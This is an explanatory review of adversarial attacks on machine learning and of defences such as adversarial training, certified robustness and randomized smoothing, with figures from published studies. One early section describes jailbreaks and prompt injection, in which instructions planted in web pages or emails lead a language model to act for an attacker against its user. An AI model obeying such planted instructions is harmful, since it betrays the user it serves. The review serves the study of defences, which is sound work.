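# General and context-specific defences against adversarial attacks on machine learning

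## Adversarial attacks, threat models and what a general defence would be

An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err or act in a way its operator did not want. In the early 2000s, spammers were already evading email filters by padding their messages with innocent words. Interest in these attacks grew sharply around 2014, after researchers found that neural networks, the layered statistical models behind modern image recognition and language software, could fail when their input was changed too slightly for a person to see.

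Defences have come more slowly than attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) complained in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refuted most papers proposing a defence. One hope is for a general defence, which would work unchanged against attacks, and in tasks or deployments, that it was not tuned for. The alternative is a context-specific defence, which is designed for the attackers, inputs, permissions and consequences of error in one deployment. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is about what "general" means, which depends on how one describes an attacker.

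### A panda and a gibbon

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda to which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

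To make the random-looking noise, the researchers calculated whether raising or lowering each number in the image file would increase the network's error. They then moved each number in that direction by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The attack takes little compute because the directions come from the gradient, a standard calculation also used to train networks.

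Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. A linear model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If there are *n* inputs and the weights have average size *m*, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by ε × *m* × *n*. With 150,000 inputs (roughly a small colour photograph), weights of average size 0.01 and ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the total by about 0.03, because it mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that neural networks behave enough like linear models for the same calculation to apply.

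### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Language models read and produce text, and the attacker writes some of the text they read. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a language model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user, who is usually the victim.

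*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats both as instances of the problem that researchers on adversarial examples have studied for a decade. Prompt injection works because an application typically joins its developer's instructions and untrusted content into one prompt, and current language models enforce no security boundary between the two, as David C explained for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

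Someone attacking an image classifier, as in the panda example, usually has to keep the picture looking the same, whereas a jailbreak need not resemble any harmless original. Nasr and colleagues point out that simple algorithms break image defences far better than people can, while skilled people still routinely outdo algorithms at attacking language models. Anyone applying a result about invisible changes to images to a chatbot therefore needs separate evidence that it holds there.

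Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from (poisoning) or reconstruct a private model from its answers (model theft). According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive systems. Poisoning and theft need their own defences, and the dispute over general defences is mostly about inputs to a trained model.

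### What a threat model contains

Calling a system "robust" is meaningless without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues count the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could show that the defence had failed.

The attacker's *goal* may be to cause any error or one particular error. The makers of a malware detector care a great deal when it classifies a malicious program as harmless, but may care little about the reverse.

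*Knowledge* and *access* usually go together. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients, as in the panda case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who see the model's scores for each possible answer from those who see only the answer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge and a no-box category for those without direct access.

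Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. An attacker can build a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting examples against the target. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested an adversarially trained network on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest white-box attack tested, and 95.7% when the same attack was run on an independently trained copy and the results transferred. Transferred attacks can greatly reduce the accuracy of a network without adversarial training.

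Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has white-box access. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box attacker with the same goal and budget, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

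The attacker's *budget* covers computation and perturbation size. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker can use a great deal of computation, and would not consider a defence computationally secure if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input.

Stating a threat model also limits what counts as breaking a defence. If a defence claims to resist one kind of change up to a certain size, Carlini and colleagues hold that a successful attack using a different kind of change does not break it, although the attack may well show that the defence is of limited practical use. This is fair to the people who build defences, but it means that a real attacker can still succeed against an unbroken defence by using changes its threat model doesn't cover.

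### Three ways to measure a change

The size of a change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. The ℓ2 norm is their straight-line length: square each change, add the squares, take the square root. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. Suppose that an image has four pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and compare two attacks on it:

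| Change to the image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All four pixels brighter by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| One pixel brighter by 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

By ℓ1 the attack on a single pixel is the smaller of the two. By ℓ2 and ℓ∞ it is the larger.

Real attacks show the same reversal. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) compared two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' digit network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the panda method in many small steps while keeping every pixel within a limit. Its successful attacks had average ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of 188.3, 8.9 and 0.6. The elastic-net attack, which tries to keep ℓ1 and ℓ2 low, averaged 49.6, 5.2 and 0.995. It changed some pixels almost from black to white but disturbed the image far less overall. A limit on ℓ∞ alone would have ruled out this attack, although it succeeded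 more often than PGD, in 85.8% of attempts against 68.5%. Sharma and Chen also judged elastic-net images to be less distorted to the eye than PGD images of similar ℓ∞ size.

Carlini and colleagues accept that threat models based on such norms are "highly limited" as descriptions of real threats, but defend them because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. That seems right for image classifiers, and it makes robustness in a norm something like a minimum requirement for robustness to real attacks.

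### Four meanings of "general"

People who ask for a general defence may want any of four things:

- Generality across attack algorithms: with the threat model fixed, the defence holds whichever method the attacker uses to search for an adversarial example.
- Generality across kinds of change: a defence against small changes to every pixel also holds against large changes to a few pixels, or against rotation.
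- Generality across tasks and models: the same recipe works on other data and other networks.
- Generality across deployments: the defence still works where the attackers, the permissions and the costs of error are different.

Mądry and colleagues' digit network shows how much these can differ. They used adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs recomputed as training proceeds, and generated those inputs using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand every gradient-based attack, and described their methods as "in a certain sense, universal".

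Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, put the published network through a much wider set of attacks, next to an ordinary network with no defence. They reported clean accuracy, the share of images classified correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share classified correctly under the attacks tested:

| | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues' network |
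|---|---:|---:|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 0.3 | 0% | 88% |
| ℓ2 changes up to 1.5 | 8% | 35% |
| Changes to at most 12 pixels | 19% | 0% |

The claim held up well within the ℓ∞ budget. No single attack pushed accuracy below 89%, and accuracy was 88% when an image counted as lost if any of the attacks fooled the network on it. The defended network did worse than the ordinary one against changes to a dozen pixels. The norms help explain this. An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 allows two pixels to change from black to white (a change of size √2, about 1.41), but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 forbids it, so the network was never trained on such images.

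Mądry and colleagues had tested with PGD and reported better results, with quite good accuracy under ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. Schott and colleagues' gradient attacks also left the network's accuracy at 88% or more for ℓ2 changes up to 1.5. But the Boundary Attack, which ignores gradients and uses only the network's final decisions, cut accuracy to 37%. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, later confirmed that this happened because ℓ∞ training on MNIST hides the gradients that attacks in other norms need, without removing the adversarial examples. Evidence that a defence is general across algorithms therefore depends on how varied the tested algorithms are.

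Rotation is a simpler counterexample. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that rotating a digit by 20° before a standard gradient attack was enough to evade the network. One could add rotated digits to the training set, but the paper leaves open whether anyone can list every kind of change an attacker might use.

Adversarial training also did poorly on a harder task. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which could change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Unlike photographs, MNIST images consist almost entirely of pure black and pure white pixels, so a program can undo many small changes by rounding. Schott and colleagues found that a network with rounding and no adversarial training still classified 64% of digits correctly under attacks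 within the ℓ∞ budget.

These figures don't measure how well a defence generalises across deployments, because none of the tests involved a deployed system. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam detector, whose attackers cannot see the model, with the vision system of a self-driving car, where the worst case matters most. A malware author can change how a program looks as long as it still does its damage, and a limit of 0.3 per pixel has no obvious counterpart for malware.

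### Where the positions part

Researchers take five broad positions on defence, and some hold more than one. Mądry and colleagues would train the model to be robust against a precisely stated class of attacks. Others want a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's output on a given input. Advocates of context-specific defence would start from the deployment and choose protections only after asking who would attack it and what harm an error would do. Some security engineers would rather limit what a fooled model can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports similar official advice, given because prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Finally, some rely on sharing defences openly and updating them as attacks improve, as Mądry and colleagues did when they published their networks and invited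 attacks, and as DARPA, the US defence research agency, later did through its GARD programme.

Researchers disagree about whether robustness carries over to attacks that a defence's designers did not anticipate. If it does, tailoring a defence to every deployment wastes effort; if it does not, defences described as general protect only against specific attacks. Researchers also disagree about whether a defence can survive an adaptive attack, one designed against that particular defence, since attackers can study a defence that is published or widely sold. Finally, they disagree about which attacks deployed systems face. Years of work on invisible changes to images are a good use of effort if real attackers make such changes or if the findings apply to other attacks, but a poor one if attackers mostly have easier methods.

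## The case for training models to be robust

A faint pattern of noise can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. One response is to build a classifier that resists such noise. Mądry and colleagues treat robustness as a property that a model can learn from examples, much as it learns to tell pandas from gibbons. A robust model would protect every application that uses it, whereas a filter or a limit on permissions protects only one.

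In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) connect robustness to "conceptual soundness", meaning that a model relies on features people would accept as good reasons for its answer. They imagine a classifier that labels a photograph "dog" because there is a tennis ball in it. It labels the dog photographs correctly, but it also labels a cat with a tennis ball "dog". Adversarial examples may have a similar cause. A network can rely on patterns that usually predict the label but have little to do with the subject of the picture, and an attacker can change those patterns without changing the subject. If so, the fault is in the model, and every product built on the model has it too.

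Ordinary training does not seem to remove vulnerability to adversarial attacks, even with plenty of data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers, the type of network behind language models, on artificial data for which the lowest error any classifier could achieve under attack can be calculated. A ten-layer model with adversarial training essentially reached that minimum, while one with standard training and abundant data stayed far from it. The researchers also tested six-layer transformers on real images from classes absent from training. Adversarial training again made them much more robust, although their accuracy on unaltered images fell.

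### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is easiest to follow in a linear classifier that labels an image "panda" if its score, a weighted sum of the inputs, is above zero. The worst attack changes every input by ε, the ℓ∞ limit, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If that sum is 10 and ε is 0.03, the attack can lower the score by 0.3, so a score of 0.25 falls to −0.05 and the label changes.

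No other attack within the budget can do more damage to this classifier, so the defender knows exactly what to train against. Suppose that 100 of the inputs have weights of size 0.04, which make up 4 of the 10 units of weight but together contribute only 0.05 to the score. Setting those weights to zero reduces the clean score to 0.20, but the attacker can now lower it by only 0.18, so the score stays positive at 0.02 and the label does not change. This is one way in which robust training can reduce clean accuracy, because the weak evidence it removes might have led to the correct answer on another picture.

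There is no such simple formula for the worst change to a neural network's input, so Mądry and colleagues search for it. Their training objective is:

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its correct label, *θ* the network's weights and *δ* a change within the budget. The loss *L* is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. In the inner part of the objective, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most, and in the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep the average loss low despite those changes. If the worst loss on a picture is low enough, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it, but this is guaranteed only if the search has found the worst change.

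With the CIFAR-10 budget of 8 out of 255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Change every colour value in a training picture by a random amount of up to 8.
2. Calculate, for each value, which direction raises the loss, and move the value by 2 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 from the original, move it back to the limit. This is the "projection" in projected gradient descent.
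4. Repeat the second and third steps until the picture has gone through them seven times.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, keeping the original label.

An attack on a colour value of 100 might start at 103, move to 105, 107 and 109, then return to 108. The next time the program uses the same picture, the weights have changed, so it computes a new attack.

Whether this works depends on how close the search comes to the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of a few test pictures. The runs ended at clearly different altered pictures, but their losses were very similar, and none was much higher than the rest. A rare, far more damaging change could still exist, but a gradient-based attacker would probably have trouble finding it too. When the researchers trained with a weaker search, the one-step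 panda attack, and a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow range of pictures that this attack produces but had no robustness to PGD.

Robust training also needs a large enough network. The boundary it learns has to keep all the permitted variations of each training picture on the correct side, and this can make it much more complicated than a boundary that only separates the pictures themselves. Small networks that could learn the task under ordinary training gave the same answer to every picture when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD.

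### Robust accuracy since 2017

Researchers have since made large gains within the same budget. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a large network on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, improved that network further by adding a processing step. MeanSparse was still the most robust entry on the RobustBench leaderboard when Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, the newest from 2024. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used a different kind of network and came close to the same robust accuracy, with better clean accuracy.

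| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ changes up to 8 out of 255 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Leaderboard's best entry of 2023 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | 2024 | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The first figure was measured with PGD and the others with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that usually finds slightly more errors, so the table, if anything, understates the improvement. All of these figures are upper limits because a better attack could lower them, a point Mangal and colleagues make about robust accuracy in general.

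On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the usual budget is half as big, at 4/255. Amini and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy there from 59.56% to 62.12%, with a model whose clean accuracy Bunzel lists as 78.80%. In Bunzel's sample, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024, so robust models have also become better at classifying ordinary pictures, at least on this task.

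Data seems to have been the largest single cause. Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real CIFAR-10 pictures and synthetic ones generated by a diffusion model. Their smaller network reached 56.9% robust accuracy (measured with PGD) and 77.2% clean accuracy when trained on real pictures alone, and 73.8% and 94.4% when trained on nine synthetic pictures for every real one. Their networks were transformers, which tend to overfit small datasets by learning the peculiarities of the training pictures, so other kinds of network may gain less from synthetic data.

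Larger networks and longer training also helped, but less. Starting from a network with 71.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, Wu and colleagues gained 0.9 percentage points from a larger network and 1.2 from training three times as long. Training the larger network five times as long gained 3.7 points.

Amini and colleagues set the current record, 75.28% robust accuracy, by adding a step to a network that had reached 73.71%, with no further training. A network passes a picture through many layers, each of which computes intermediate numbers called features. The added step compares each feature with its average over the training pictures and replaces it with that average if the two are close. They reason that small variations around the average carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. The step helps little on a network without adversarial training. Amini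 and colleagues acknowledge that it also hides gradients, as ℓ∞ training did on MNIST. However, robust accuracy also improved under attacks that do not use gradients, and an adaptive attack lowered it only slightly. The gain is therefore probably real, though the 75.28% is less certain than the 73.71%.

### A ceiling near 90%

A quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures still fool the best network. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to work out whether more computation would close the gap. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic images, one formula reduces to:

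*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

*N* is the number of weights in the network and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* is constant. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Matching human performance, which they estimate is at almost the same level, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their best network took somewhat more than 10^21 operations.

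The researchers suspected that part of the problem lay in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. They judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the animal or vehicle in its label. Some had become ambiguous. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the attack had made the picture look so much like another class that most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer as the network. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and a change of 8 out of 255 in every value is sometimes enough to turn one object into another.

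If people correctly classify all the pictures that the network got right, their average on the full test would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the invalid pictures, the network scores 79.49% and people score 96.46%. Both human figures are imprecise because they come from only three raters, who were hardly independent as members of the research team. But anyone can inspect the invalid pictures, and they make 100% an unreasonable target at this budget.

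This makes the remaining gap smaller than it looks, but does not remove it. People still do much better than the network on valid pictures, and the formulas suggest that larger versions of current methods would need an absurd amount of compute to catch up. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted these formulas to one family of networks on one dataset, so a better design could beat the predictions. They call for more efficient training algorithms and improved designs. So far, though, Wu and colleagues' transformers have reached about the same robust accuracy as the best older designs.

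### The loss of clean accuracy

Most inputs to most systems are not attacks, and a robust model may make more errors on these ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

Bunzel argues that research papers have hidden this loss of accuracy by comparing robust models mainly with one another. A paper might report 84% clean accuracy without saying whether an ordinary model would have scored 86% or 94%. Where he could find results for an ordinary network of the same design, robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The gap was 14 points on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The most robust models were also less accurate than the best ordinary models of any design, by 5.9 points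 on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Comparing identical designs is a fairer way to measure how much accuracy is lost to adversarial training, but someone choosing a model for a product would want to know about the best alternative.

Suppose that every attack succeeds against an ordinary model and that all errors are equally harmful. On CIFAR-10, where the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy, the most robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up more than about 7% of inputs. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 16%. Few systems are likely to face attacks that often, so the case for a robust model usually depends on errors under attack being much more harmful than ordinary ones. That may well be true of a malware detector, but is less likely to be true of an app that sorts holiday photographs.

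Defenders of robust training reply that the loss of accuracy is not inevitable. Mangal and colleagues argue that, in theory, accuracy and robustness do not conflict if pictures of different classes are far enough apart. A classifier could then give the correct answer everywhere within the budget around each picture, because the regions around pictures of different classes would not overlap. Tsipras and colleagues had argued in 2019 that the trade-off was inherent, but the two positions rest on different assumptions about the data. A robust model has to ignore useful evidence that is so weak that an attacker can reverse it within the budget, as in the linear example, and it loses accuracy unless the strong evidence is always enough by itself.

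In tests by Wu and colleagues, training with synthetic images raised both clean and robust accuracy, which suggests that a shortage of data had caused much of the earlier loss of clean accuracy. They also varied a training setting that gives more weight to robustness and less to clean accuracy. As they raised it from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% when the setting was 3, so raising it further reduced clean accuracy without improving robustness. Some of the published loss of clean accuracy may therefore come from poorly chosen settings.

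However, the invalid pictures found by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 classes are not always far enough apart at a budget of 8. The theoretical argument shows that an accurate and robust classifier can exist, but not how to train one. On CIFAR-100, the most robust model has only 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 96.08% on clean pictures. A practical solution for tasks with many similar classes still seems far off.

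### The cost of training

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because the program has to attack each picture before the network can learn from it. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Larger networks and datasets multiply the compute further. Their best model used 300 million different synthetic images for what they call a "toy" dataset.

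The same study found that earlier researchers had wasted much of their computation by training networks that were too large on too little data. With the same computing budget as the previous record-holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and improved robust accuracy by about one percentage point. The smaller network also takes less than a third as much computation to run. Using their formulas, they predict that halving the size of an efficiently trained network would require only about 10% more training computation for the same result. That could be worthwhile for a widely used model, because the developer trains it once and saves a little computation each time someone uses it.

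Expense is therefore a weaker objection than lost accuracy for a company with a valuable image classifier and a clear idea of what attackers can change. Expense matters more if robustness to one kind of change does not carry over to others, because the company might then have to pay for more training each time attackers switch methods.

### Language models

Developers can apply the same idea to a language model by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Against jailbreaks, they would search for prompts that get a forbidden answer and train the model to refuse them. Against prompt injections, they would plant instructions in documents and train the model to carry on with the user's task. But text comes in separate units called tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by 2 out of 255 as they can a pixel value. The inner search has to try different tokens instead.

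In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues measured how model size and computation affect this kind of defence. They tested Pythia models with up to about 12 billion weights and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. Most of the tasks involved classification, such as deciding whether an email was spam, and one tested whether a chat model would refuse harmful requests. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the text. The main attack, GCG, used gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Howe and colleagues defined the attack success rate as the share of examples the model handled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

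Larger models were not reliably more robust without safety training. When models judged whether film reviews were positive, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But when they classified spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when they compared the lengths of two words. These results are evidence against the idea that models will become robust just by becoming more capable.

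The pattern was clearer for chat models that had already been through safety training. On harmful requests, GCG succeeded less often as the models got larger. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example, as they found in their own adversarial training experiments. The larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each example takes more computation to process. A larger model may therefore help developers who have few good examples of attacks, unless they are short of computing power.

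Attackers can also use more computation, and their success rate rose smoothly as they did, including against adversarially trained models. At every model size tested, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation raised the attacker's success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might eventually take more computation to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation beyond the sizes they tested, and it concerns how fast each side's computation grows, not which side needs more today. A developer runs a round of adversarial training once, whereas the GCG attacker in these experiments had to repeat the search for every message.

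Letting a model reason for longer before it answers may also help. Howe and colleagues cite work by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) suggesting that more computation at run time can reliably improve robustness, though the operator would have to pay for it on every request, including harmless ones.

Adversarial training has another problem with language models that more computation may not solve. It worked on images because PGD seems to find close to the worst changes the budget allows, so the network trains on attacks about as strong as any it is likely to meet within that budget. For text, as Nasr and colleagues observed, skilled people are still better at finding attacks than search algorithms are. A developer who trains a language model only on attacks found by those algorithms will leave out some of the most effective ones.

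## The case for proven guarantees, and what a certificate leaves open

Better training raises robust accuracy, but it cannot show that a model will withstand untried attacks. A certificate provides that assurance within a set perturbation budget, because its proof covers every change the budget permits, whether or not a known attack would find it.

Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates can therefore end the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that today's certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. The two groups largely agree on the mathematics but disagree about its value to someone who runs a real system, which depends on what the proofs cover.

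### Stable, but not necessarily correct

A certificate applies to one input. Given a model and a picture, a certifying program returns a radius within which no change to the picture can alter the model's label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate shows that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If a model mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every picture within that radius.

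Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate of at least a chosen radius. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

For the linear classifier with a score of 0.25 and absolute weights that add up to 10, dividing the score by 10 proves that no ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.025 can bring the score to zero. This kind of proof is much harder for neural networks. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that finding the exact answer is NP-complete for a common type of network, so known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for checking even a small, already trained network could take five minutes per picture to settle up to 80% of cases.

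Practical methods may fail to certify an input that is robust, but they should never certify one that is not.

### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation is one way to check every permitted change at once. It replaces each colour value with the range of values an attacker could give it, then works out the lowest and highest value each feature could take at every layer. For a weighted sum, the highest value combines the top of the range for inputs with positive weights and the bottom of the range for inputs with negative weights. The last layer gives a range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest possible score for "panda" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

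The calculated ranges are usually too wide because the program ignores how features depend on one another. Suppose that *x* lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* between 0.1 and 0.3. One layer computes *x* + *y*, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and also passes on *x*. The next layer subtracts *x* from *x* + *y*, which leaves *y*, and *y* is never negative. But the program uses only the two ranges, so it calculates the lowest possible result as 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If a negative result would change the label, the program cannot issue a certificate, even though no attack exists.

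These errors build up from layer to layer. A related method, convex relaxation, tracks approximate linear relations between features and usually gives tighter ranges. Developers also add a term to the training loss that penalises wide ranges.

According to Cullen and colleagues, both methods still take too much time and memory to use on complex networks or high-dimensional inputs. Until recently, the methods also worked with only a few types of network. Bound propagation therefore suits small models best, especially when the threat is an ℓ∞ change, because an ℓ∞ budget is already a set of ranges.

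### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

Instead of analysing a finished network, a developer can build one whose scores cannot change quickly. A network's Lipschitz constant, *L*, is the most by which it can multiply the size of a change on the way from input to scores. If *M* is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, the certified ℓ2 radius is:

*r* = *M* / (*L*√2)

The √2 appears because an attacker closes the gap most efficiently by lowering the winning score and raising the runner-up by equal amounts. An ordinary prediction gives *M*, and *L* is known in advance, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

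A large gap is not evidence of robustness unless *L* is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a CIFAR-10 picture. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 closed it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a gap of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

Every network built from standard layers other than attention has a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit, but this is often far too high. If each of twenty layers can double a change in its input, the limit is about a million, even if no real input triggers all the doublings. Developers therefore try to keep each layer's constant at 1, usually with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a layer's features without stretching them. A penalty during training brings the weights close to orthogonal, but not exactly. To make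 them exactly orthogonal, a developer can calculate the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or design the training step so that it moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) changed the training step. They replaced the convolutions usual in image networks with shifts of features between neighbouring positions, and trained networks with up to 2 billion weights. These kept improving as they grew, whereas earlier Lipschitz networks had soon stopped. Adding synthetic pictures to the training data raised the certified accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network with 256 million weights from 73.2% to 79.2% at a radius of 0.14.

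The main limitation is which architectures can be used. Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of an input, has no finite Lipschitz constant. This rules out standard transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

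A certificate also depends on the program that computes it. Some programs estimate *L* with a method that approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates *L* and overstates the radius. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who checked a certifying program with formal verification software and found exploitable errors in a widely cited earlier implementation. In one demonstration, that implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though a large share of them had adversarial examples within that distance. Brau and colleagues also note that LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic in training, so its guarantee depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole process.

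### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier because it changes only how the classifier is used. In the tests reported in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), the program made 10,000 copies of a picture and added different random noise to each. The classifier labelled every copy, and the most common label became the answer. If the vote was too close, the program gave no answer.

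The certified radius depends on how clearly the winner beats the runner-up:

*r* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The winner's probability is *p*A and the runner-up's is *p*B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.1 into −1.28. With σ = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

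The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. For any classifier, a change of ℓ2 size *d* can lower Φ⁻¹(*p*A) and raise Φ⁻¹(*p*B), each by at most *d*/σ. At a distance of 0.64, both can reach zero, giving an even vote. Smoothing therefore puts a Lipschitz limit on the vote, as Brau and colleagues point out, without restricting the network inside.

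The classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures, which ordinary classifiers do badly. Many recent methods first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to remove noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned pictures can differ from the originals in ways that confuse the classifier, so they searched for noise that led to especially misleading cleaned pictures and trained the classifier on them.

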